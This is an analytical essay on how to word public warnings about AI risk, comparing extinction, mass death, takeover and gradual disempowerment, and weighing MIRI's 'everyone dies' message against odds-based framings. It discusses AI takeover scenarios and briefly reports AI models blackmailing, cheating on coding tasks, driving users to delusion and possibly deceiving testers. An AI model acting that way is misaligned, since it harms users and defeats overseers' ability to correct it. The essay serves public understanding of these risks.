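# How to warn about AI when the outcome could be extinction or the loss of human control

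## What AI risk warnings are about, from extinction to loss of control

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence warn that it could one day wipe out humanity or take control from humans. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, traces this idea to two mathematicians. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. Today's warnings mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

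The warnings don't all describe the same outcome. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, shared the alarm but focused on loss of control. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die".

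Killing "most people" would leave some alive, and a loss of control might kill no one, so neither is the same as extinction. Yet Chivers (2026) reported Christiano's fear of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Adding a probability does not make clear which outcome is meant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but that phrase does not specify an event. Insiders call such figures "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) objects that the term can refer to AI killing everyone within ten years, or within two centuries, or only if someone builds superintelligence. Nesov adds in *Levels of Doom* that some people mean that humanity dies and others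 that it loses power, so two people can argue about the odds while thinking of different events.

### Four outcomes

Extinction is the death of every human being. Veiga's list of possible routes to a global catastrophe includes an AI system that identifies a lethal pathogen, deploys weapons or disrupts the networks that supply food and energy. Such a catastrophe is an extinction if nobody survives it. Extinction need not be violent. One commenter on Nesov's post remembered an online poll on whether readers would call it doom if everyone now alive had a happy life and died of old age, but no more children were born. That future fits the definition of extinction, though it would happen slowly.

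A catastrophe could also kill billions of people and spare the rest, which is closer to what Christiano wrote. The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a similar outcome after a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. If AI caused the catastrophe, the survivors might barely subsist on the margins of a world that machines run, with no prospect of regaining control of it.

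Humans could also lose control while nearly everyone survives. AI systems might control the armies, the power grid and the money, and let people keep their homes and even their elections, but block any decision the systems opposed. Nesov thinks something like this could happen if AIs cared about humanity just enough to preserve it, at least for a while, and imagines humans in "purely ornamental roles". Researchers disagree about how many people would die while AI systems were taking control.

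The event that would bring this about is usually called an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. The term covers how humanity loses power but not what happens to people afterwards, so a takeover could also end in mass death or extinction. In an online exchange with Jhrosenberg, a member of the team behind a forecasting study, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt specified that the AIs in control must be ones nobody meant as successors, or successors so badly aligned that the people who appointed them would come to regret it. Greenblatt called it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex. In September 2026, Veiga reports, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to "take over" the internet within six months to a year, which would be a smaller event than an AI takeover in the sense used here.

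Humans could also lose their influence without a seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. As AI replaces that labour, these systems need people less. A firm that employs no one has less reason to care what workers want, and a government that can raise its revenue from automated industry has less reason to care about its citizens. This can happen without any AI plotting against people, through replacements that can each look sensible to whoever makes them.

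Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. They separate relative disempowerment, where humans hold a shrinking share of power but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, where people can no longer secure what they need. They compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a rich and technically advanced economy but have no say in what it does with them. They think the process could plausibly end in extinction. Whether it would go that far is debatable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence declines.

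The general term for what happens in the last two futures is disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive. The term does not cover a population that loses control for a decade and then recovers it.

### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers use the term "existential risk", which is broad enough to cover all four outcomes. Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002) by describing "terminal" harms, which either annihilate their victims or permanently cripple their chance of living the life they aspire to. His examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. Like the prisoner, humanity could survive and still lose everything it might have become.

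*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom sorts these risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches its full technological capability; flawed realization, where it reaches that capability but in a dismal and irreparable form; and subsequent ruination, where a good start later goes irreversibly wrong. A takeover with survivors would probably belong under flawed realization. Bostrom noted even then that most discussion had dealt only with extinction.

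Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live for another billion years. He expected most people to think the opposite. His argument depends on the survivors being able to recover. If they live under machines that permanently prevent them from rebuilding, the first war's outcome is much closer to the second's.

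Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests several definitions, beginning with the one most listeners would give, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves rejects it. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the worry, and a definition limited to extinction leaves out futures about as bad in which people survive, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the world for good. On the definition Greaves prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Expected value is an average over the possible futures, each weighted by its probability, and the measure of "large" is what humanity would lose by going extinct at once and painlessly. Leaving aside the condition of permanence, an event C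 qualifies if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

where E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is its value if C happens, E_X(V) is its value if humanity goes extinct immediately, and α is a fraction that Greaves would set at 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. Set immediate extinction at 0 and the present outlook at 100. A takeover that leaves everyone alive with an outlook worth 5 is an existential catastrophe on either setting. One that leaves an outlook worth 30 counts at 50% and fails to count at 90%.

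In the formula, deaths matter only through their effect on value. Greaves would still call a world dictatorship an existential catastrophe if it had about a 1% chance of falling, so the loss doesn't have to be certain. The definition can also exclude events that most people would consider the worst of all. Greaves says that if intelligent, sentient successors replaced humans and flourished, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. In ordinary words, an existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become.

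Greaves concedes in a footnote that "existential" is a poor fit for cases that are not obviously about anything's existence, and people do tend to use the word to mean only extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory measures public awareness of existential risk from AI by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years. Specialists also blur the two terms, so *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide written for them, recommends the word "extinction" whenever extinction is the subject. Jhrosenberg's forecasting team counted extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", for which one criterion was a world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year. That definition would seem to exclude a takeover that left people alive in a rich economy run by machines. These examples show how writers use the term and are only indirect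 evidence of what listeners understand by it. But a speaker who uses "existential" to include a future in which we all survive without power should expect few people to understand that.

### The 2023 statement

The best-known warning about AI names only one outcome, extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence, which called for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war.

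*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the one-sentence statement, which it paraphrased as a warning of an "existential threat to humanity". The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben.

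The organisers wrote in a preamble that they kept the statement brief because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short one might open up the discussion. The statement's brevity also left no room for the other outcomes. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, did mention "disempowerment", but as an immediate risk alongside misinformation, separate from the threat that future AIs could pose to human existence. He evidently meant something nearer and milder than a permanent loss of control. The Center has since given the page a blunter title, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

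In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Its preamble gives a longer list of risks, from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through losses of freedom and control, to "potential human extinction". Almost 65,000 people signed that month. News coverage could still reduce the list to extinction, as The Daily Beast did in its headline *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. The headline had some basis, since Russell had written of extinction in a comment on the statement, but readers would not have learned from it that the signatories feared anything else.

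### Informing and persuading

A warning can be judged by whether it informs, leaving listeners with accurate beliefs, or by whether it persuades, making them concerned or leading them to act. Accuracy is hard to check here because nobody can compare a forecast of an unprecedented event with the result in advance. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, calls the likelihood of losing control of AI "unusually ambiguous" (quoted by Veiga). A fair minimum is that listeners should know which outcome the speaker fears, how likely the speaker thinks it is, and roughly how far other experts disagree. Speakers can fall short of that by understatement as easily as by exaggeration. Coxon accuses executives and senior researchers of softening their language in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

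A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 illustrates how the two tests can give different results. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, then answered objections from the moderator, Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and average confidence also rose. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while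 two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

The event worked as persuasion, at least for one evening and with an audience that had chosen to come. The survey did not test whether it also informed anyone. Two people could both have ticked 60–80%, one expecting everyone to die and the other expecting humanity to live on under the control of machines. The talk would have alarmed both, but the second would have misunderstood what Soares was predicting.

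People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how to word their warnings. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky state the outcome flatly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others would warn that AI could permanently take power from humanity, give odds, and say openly that many or most people might survive. A third group would begin with harms people already see. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk showed the least.

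## The case for saying that everyone will die

The bluntest warning comes from Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Kelsey Piper writes in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, her review of the pair's 2025 book for The Argument, that Yudkowsky has argued for almost two decades that AI smarter than people would end life on Earth. He and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Governments would track every data centre to enforce it, much as they enforce nuclear treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe a softer warning could win such a ban.

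### The claim in full

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) predicts that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", two conditions that the title leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not exaggerating for effect. They argue that training gives an AI preferences that nobody can choose or predict, and that a superintelligence would kill people as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They also call the situation "not hopeless", because nobody has built such a machine yet and governments can still prevent it.

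The book does not predict when this will happen. Its online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, separates easy predictions from hard ones. It gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" goes further than the book by giving a date. The book's prediction also does not cover every kind of AI. Raemon, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, explains in *The title is reasonable* that "it" in the book's title means a system able to defeat humanity, and that its authors have some hope for narrow systems that do biomedical research.

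Because the claim is conditional, a person can accept it and still think extinction unlikely. Let C stand for someone building superintelligence under the book's conditions. Then

P(extinction by this route) = P(C) × P(extinction | C)

and the title concerns only the last term, which the authors put close to 1. Someone who put that term at 95%, but saw only a 20% chance of C, would put extinction by this route at 19%. Piper takes a position of this kind. She grants that everybody would die if a company built a fully general superintelligence, and bets that the companies will fall short of one.

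Readers also dispute how much C covers. One commenter on Raemon's essay expects huge numbers of less capable AIs to work on safety before anyone builds superintelligence, so that by then neither the techniques nor the understanding would resemble today's. Read narrowly, the book's claim would not apply to that future. The commenter thinks the claim is meant to apply anyway, and disagrees with it there, because trustworthy earlier AIs might work out how to make their successors safe. Raemon granted that people can reasonably disagree about how far methods would have to change.

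### Why not begin with something milder?

Many people who worry about superintelligence talk in public about job losses or chatbots that help terrorists instead. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against this approach. People are good at spotting evasion, and arguments about a problem the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong. Frank talk about superintelligence also gets a better reception than its advocates fear. Remedies for lesser harms don't address the danger from superintelligence, since a rule against deepfakes would leave companies free to build one. Finally, time may be short, as company heads were saying in 2025 that AI could outperform human researchers within one to four years. That leaves little time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to the risk of extinction.

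The argument about remedies is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on guessing how listeners will react. If the danger is a machine that nobody can control, only measures that stop or control such machines will help, and voters won't demand those measures to prevent a danger they haven't been told about. Piper reports that Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about more moderate campaigners, who warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. Someone who thought a plane had an even chance of crashing would ground it before running tests.

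The evidence that people respond well to frank talk is weaker. Soares describes a dinner at which guests who were worried about AI would mention only dangers such as terrorists using it. An elected official replied that his own fears were much worse, because AI that improves itself could wipe out humanity and someone might build it within three years. But the official already believed this, so the story is little evidence that frank talk changes minds.

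A dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill, was no more conclusive. The bill, which was vetoed, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls that a friend who helped write the bill thought the veto proved Soares wrong, since a slightly tamer bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill's demands were so mild that politicians had taken it for ordinary industrial regulation. He argues that nobody who believed everyone was going to die would ask for annual reports, but he concedes that the episode fits both accounts.

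Soares also argues that a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone encourages listeners to treat the belief as shameful, because they pick up on social cues. He advises speaking as though the concern is sensible and widely shared, and pointing out that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share it. A commenter objected that people dislike hearing a contentious claim presented as obvious, because it makes them wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares agreed that speakers should keep in mind what their listeners already believe.

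MIRI had adopted the blunt approach as policy the year before. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said that other organisations already offer "the watered-down version" and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Its main reason was that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants. MIRI accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" but expected its reputation for straight talking to survive. The policy risks losing influence now in the hope of being heard later, which is hard to reconcile with Soares's warning that there may not be much time.

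Most of these arguments support candour, and a speaker can be candid without being certain. Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, and thinks that most people could then die. To follow Soares's advice, he would have to say exactly that, rather than that everyone will die. Soares seems to accept this, since one of his examples of courageous speech is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", a statement of likelihood based on the speaker's own model. The case for saying flatly that everyone will die therefore depends on whether the speaker is nearly certain and whether listeners understand what a flat statement means.

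### The friend with the poison

Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain than their title sounds. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, they write that they don't intend the title to convey "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, who would then be paralysed from the neck down, but nobody would mention that in the shout. Further down the page, they qualify the claim by saying that our loved ones will die "with very high probability" unless governments step in.

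The comparison is fair to the speaker, because people often state near-certainties without qualification and nobody calls it lying. But the friend can supply the missing "almost certainly", because everyone knows roughly what poison does and that hospitals sometimes save people who swallow it. Few of us know that much about superintelligence, so we have to rely mostly on the speaker's words. The friend also loses nothing by putting down the vial. A country that gives up superintelligence loses the cures and wealth that its builders promise, so it has more reason to ask how sure the speaker is.

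Someone who reads only the title would not know that experts' estimates differ widely. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the odds of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Hinton put them at 10–20% and called any such figure a wild guess. The two may have had different outcomes in mind.

Readers have interpreted the authors' wording differently. *Book review*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, quotes the passage about hyperbole and objects that the authors "convey that they have certain knowledge about the outcomes". The magazine Phi/AI took the title literally, "though not with 100% probability". Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed these arguments for years, stresses in *Book Review* that the authors mean "everyone dies" very literally, and would himself put "probably" before "dies". These are only a few readers who chose to write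 about the book, so their reactions can't show how common either reading is. They do suggest that a flat statement sounds most like a claim of certainty to people who haven't seen the authors' qualifications elsewhere, and most people who see a book's title will never open its online supplement.

The authors insist that they are not exaggerating, which makes this more likely. Their insistence stops readers from dismissing the sentence as a slogan, but it also discourages them from reading it as loosely as they would normally read an emphatic warning. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* is blunt without being absolute. It considers a single, tightly controlled international project to build advanced AI and says that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die".

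### Raemon's defence of the title

Some people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears still dislike the title, and Raemon answers three of their complaints. One is that the pair exaggerated. Raemon treats this as an accusation of dishonesty and rejects it, because years of consistent writing show that they literally believe what they wrote. This answers the accusation well, but it doesn't settle whether listeners end up with accurate beliefs, since a sincere speaker can still mislead people.

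Another complaint is that the authors are wildly overconfident and will damage everyone else's credibility. Raemon saw no obvious mistake in their reasoning and asked critics to say which step they reject. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replied in the comments that no single step is the problem. Nanda read the book as defending odds above 98%, and thought nobody could justify such a figure on a question this complex with so little data. In Nanda's view, odds above 20% would be much easier to defend and would be enough to justify many of the same conclusions. Nanda expected thoughtful readers to reject the message because it was stronger than it needed to be, but still thought the book was probably doing more good than harm.

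Raemon has the most sympathy for the complaint that the loudest voices will also be the most simplistic. Raemon agrees that publicity favours sensational claims, but says people are also biased towards assuming that things will be all right. In Raemon's view, anyone who believes that everyone will *probably* die should argue for that publicly. Raemon also considers an alternative title, "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", which more people worried about AI could have supported. One argument against that title is that Yudkowsky and Soares had already spent about eight years toning down their message on other people's advice, and in their view the result was a race to build what they feared. Another is that a blunt faction can make a moderate one look reasonable.

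Raemon argues that a title can be false without being irresponsible, and imagines a book from the 1950s called "Nuclear War would kill us all". Raemon thinks the claim would have been wrong, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but still reasonable to argue for, especially if the book acknowledged that a milder nuclear winter would leave civilisation in ruins and some people alive. Raemon would have welcomed a correction of the science, but considers critics who would have attacked the book over the difference "obnoxious pedants".

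The comparison works for anyone deciding whether to risk a nuclear war, because the ruin of civilisation is reason enough not to. It works less well for a government deciding whether to store seed and dig shelters, which would be vital, but only if some people survived. With AI, the distinction affects the right wording for the warning, though Raemon doubts that it changes any decision, because the futures in which people survive a takeover would still be terrible. Raemon puts the chance that everyone would die if somebody built "it" at about 60%, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at about 80%. On those figures, people would survive in a quarter of the catastrophes, which "everyone loses" would describe but "everyone dies" would not.

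### Whether anyone can test the thesis

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more basic objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and write that its critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a prediction about future AI is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence, and that a theory can't gain that support if it predicts nothing about today's systems. They don't demand an actual murderous superintelligence as proof, but they expected data in the book and found parables and analogies.

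The supplement does offer some data in a list of six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and driving users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what one would expect from AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. They also object to Yudkowsky and Soares treating friendly behaviour as weak evidence on the grounds that companies train chatbots to seem friendly. They write that one could dismiss anybody's kindness that way, since a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

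S.K., a forum user, replies point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. argues that some of the behaviour does look alien, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals. S.K. also argues that no present AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that would turn on us once it was strong enough has no reason to try now. A commenter on a repost of the essay defends the general method, pointing out that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can still give grounds for concern before then. It can also be easier to predict an outcome than the steps that lead to it. For example, an amateur who plays a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can be fairly sure of losing.

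The charge of untestability goes too far as it stands. Barnett and colleagues also write that people rarely catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If so, the theory does make a prediction about present systems, and they think it has failed. They are on firmer ground when they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new observation afterwards. Evidence has to be able to count both ways. If H is the theory of alien drives and E is some strange behaviour in a current model, then

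P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

If strange behaviour would raise confidence in H, its absence must lower it, though perhaps only slightly, because present confidence is an average of what it would be in each case. Suppose that a truly friendly AI would give a friendly answer 99% of the time, and an alien one trained to act friendly would do so 95% of the time. A friendly answer then favours the explanation that the AI is truly friendly by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. Millions of such answers add less evidence than they would if they were independent, since the same training could have produced all of them.

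Part of the disagreement is about whether a decisive test can come in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets one try, because any method of controlling AI must work the first time a system is strong enough to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control only in some circumstances, and engineers find faults and fix them. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. Companies have made chatbots more obedient by patching them from one version to the next, which is evidence for this approach. But it doesn't show that patching would still work on a system that understood it was being tested and could gain by deceiving its testers.

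All this makes near-certainty hard to justify, though it doesn't make the thesis false. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with Barnett and colleagues that a credible prediction needs a supported theory. It is wary of high probabilities because pessimists disagree so much about why doom should follow, but it doesn't dismiss the danger. Piper finished the book still unsure whether anyone could shape an AI's aims well enough to keep people safe, and thought the book had proved "a fair bit less" than it stated. She still calls the race to superintelligence insane.

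### The endorsements as evidence

Soares's best evidence that people will listen to blunt warnings is the praise the book received before publication. *A case for courage* describes how he and Yudkowsky collected it. Cold emails to very famous people mostly failed. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had endorsed it in public. National security professionals responded far better. Of the roughly seven they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a tiny sample, but a good response from people with no obvious reason to flatter two AI researchers.

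The supplement quotes six people with backgrounds in national security, and only Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the US president, endorses the prediction outright. He calls the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" lead to human annihilation. Fiona Hill and Emma Sky praise the book but attribute its conclusions to the authors. R.P. Eddy wants guardrails but will "keep betting on humanity". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, says in a longer version of her endorsement on the book's website that readers don't have to agree with the prediction to find the book worth reading.

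Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the US military's Joint AI Center, is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he allows that this may be a failure of his own imagination. He still thinks it is time for "prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes", and considers Soares and Yudkowsky's proposals worth serious thought. So the categorical warning didn't drive him away, and he supported precautions without believing it. But Soares and Yudkowsky had sent these readers a whole book, with its conditions and arguments, so we can learn little from their replies about how people respond to the bare sentence. Nobody sent the same people a version with "probably" in the title, so we can't compare the two.

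## The case for warning of takeover and giving odds

Some people who fear an AI takeover think "everyone dies" is an inaccurate description of it, and Greenblatt has made this objection repeatedly. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, he guesses that a takeover would have about a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who calls his views a less extreme version of MIRI's, wrote in the comments on MIRI's communications strategy that killing everyone is "a very plausible outcome" but not the most likely one.

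Greenblatt objects partly to how people arrive at the claim that AI will kill literally everyone. He finds that they examine the arguments against a takeover seriously but give less attention to the reasons an AI that took over might not kill everyone. It might care about humans very slightly, or expect to gain something by sparing them. As evidence he quotes Soares, who once admitted that he hadn't "much tried to think about the specifics" of whether humanity would end in oblivion or in something like an alien zoo. Soares thought the question mattered little next to the loss of the rest of the universe. The supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book later argued the point, but Greenblatt thought it still failed to answer the best counterarguments.

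Greenblatt also dislikes the word "notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for the work of stopping AI from killing everybody. He thinks it misleads when the person using it doubts that everyone would die. He compares that person to someone who tries to limit Vladimir Putin's power and describes the job as stopping Putin from killing everybody in the United States. Asked whether they really expect that, they would have to say no, and explain that they fear a catastrophic war and bad people holding power for a long time.

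He thinks it reasonable and honest for someone to say that a misaligned AI takeover will kill everyone if they put the chance that it would do so above about 75%. A member of MIRI's staff replied that they would not use such confident language if they gave humanity even a 10% chance of a small, pleasant future under AI control. They thought that future far less likely, and would want MIRI to change its message if its view changed, even if the new message was less forceful. The two broadly agree that the wording should depend on the odds, but they estimate those odds differently.

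### How the outcomes get confused

In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov distinguishes between extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a good future in which people have the resources and freedom to develop as far as they like. Disempowerment causes most of the confusion because some people see it as a step towards extinction and others as a decent way to live. They then mistake an argument about one outcome for an argument about another.

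A warning of takeover withstands an objection that could weaken a warning of extinction. If campaigners say a superintelligence would wipe out humanity to use the Earth's resources for something else, critics can reply that sparing people would take less than a billionth of everything the AI could eventually own, so even a slight liking for us would keep us alive. Greenblatt takes this reply seriously. But it assumes that the AI owns nearly everything and that people live because it lets them, which is disempowerment. Nesov even uses the same reasoning to predict disempowerment. An AI may well keep humans alive because doing so takes few resources, but it probably won't let them have a large share of the universe. He thinks many of Yudkowsky's arguments still hold if AIs care just enough to preserve us, so objections that work only against extinction don't address the concern of anyone who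 considers disempowerment a comparable problem.

Probabilities can cause the same confusion. Imagine a forecaster who gives extinction a 5% chance, survival without control 55%, and survival with control 40%. Since an extinct humanity controls nothing,

P(permanent loss of control) = P(extinction) + P(survival without control) = 5% + 55% = 60%

A forecaster who is asked only about extinction can truthfully answer "5%", and many listeners will conclude that things will almost certainly go well, even if the forecaster thinks disempowerment is likely. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, for example, gives a 60% chance of disempowerment, because its author found it hard to imagine a vastly cleverer and faster AI taking direction from biological humans in the long run. The author thought a catastrophe with mass deaths was much less likely. About 80% of the 21 people who answered the poll on what counts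 as doom did not include disempowerment. They were a tiny group of volunteers, but they were interested enough in AI risk to answer detailed questions about it.

Nesov notices the problem in public statements too. Ben Mann of Anthropic told an interviewer that his "x-risk" probability was between 0 and 10%. If he meant extinction, he may still expect humanity to lose control. If he meant existential risk as Bostrom defines it, he was unusually optimistic. Pessimists can mislead in the other direction if they announce a very high chance of doom but privately put the chance of extinction at only about 50%. Nesov would drop the word "doom" and have people say what they expect about both extinction and permanent disempowerment.

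### When a critic refutes only the extinction claim

To refute a warning that everyone will die, a critic only has to show that some people would probably survive. Listeners can then easily feel that the whole warning has failed, even if the critic said nothing about whether AI could take power. Greenblatt gave this kind of reason for raising the subject at all when he wrote, in the comments on *The title is reasonable*, that smart people notice incorrect or weak arguments.

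Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes the book's certainty. It summarizes the book as claiming that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone, and answers that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The first "inevitably" is unfair, since Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can still prevent superintelligence. The demand for evidence is a natural response to the second, and someone who warned of a one-in-four chance would have less to prove. But the review also calls the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress", and Reason, a libertarian magazine, would probably have opposed a worldwide ban whatever odds the book gave, so the review is weak evidence that the wording lost them a supporter.

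A dispute with the philosopher William MacAskill is more telling because he takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book by arguing that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in everything that would have to go right in a race to superintelligence, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book had made a much stronger claim, and that this was the one he had criticized. The weaker claim might justify strong precautions, but he said he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and also thought a global moratorium was the only workable way to reduce it. So lower odds may be easier to defend, but they may also win less support for the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

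Some people reject the extinction claim without rejecting the whole warning. The retired general Shanahan, for example, still supported precautions. But someone who has seen only the sentence "everyone dies" and rejects it has no other part of the warning to consider. These few cases can't show how often either reaction happens. Experiments on how people respond to hedged claims are better evidence about trust.

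### Whether the difference should change what anyone does

Greenblatt weakens his own case for precision. In the Redwood Research notes he writes that, on typical worldviews, whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90% shouldn't much affect your actions, because humans would lose control either way and the long-run future would be much worse. Christiano similarly thought that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance, and that this difference mattered far less than whether people believe any of it could happen. Another commenter thought most US policymakers would care little whether 99% or 100% of people died. If they are right, insisting on the difference looks like the pedantry that Raemon complained about.

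One reason to warn of takeover is that a warning should be true. Christiano said he objected to the simplified message because he thought it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. Soares defends his wording because he thinks survival is less likely than Greenblatt does, and because he counts more outcomes as death. If an AI remade people into creatures as different from us as dogs are from wolves, or sold digital copies of us to aliens, he would tell a general audience that we had died, because he expects that listing such exceptions would only confuse and frustrate them. Greenblatt was happy to count horrifying alterations and forced copying as death, but said it made little difference, since he expects some humans to be alive in the normal sense in most takeovers.

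A caveat can be dishonest if the speaker doesn't share the doubt it expresses. One critic urged MIRI to tell the public that experts are split and nobody knows whether superintelligence would be safe. A staff member answered that it would be dishonest for MIRI to say "we're really not sure", because its leaders are sure. MIRI could still report that other experts disagree, as the critic wanted.

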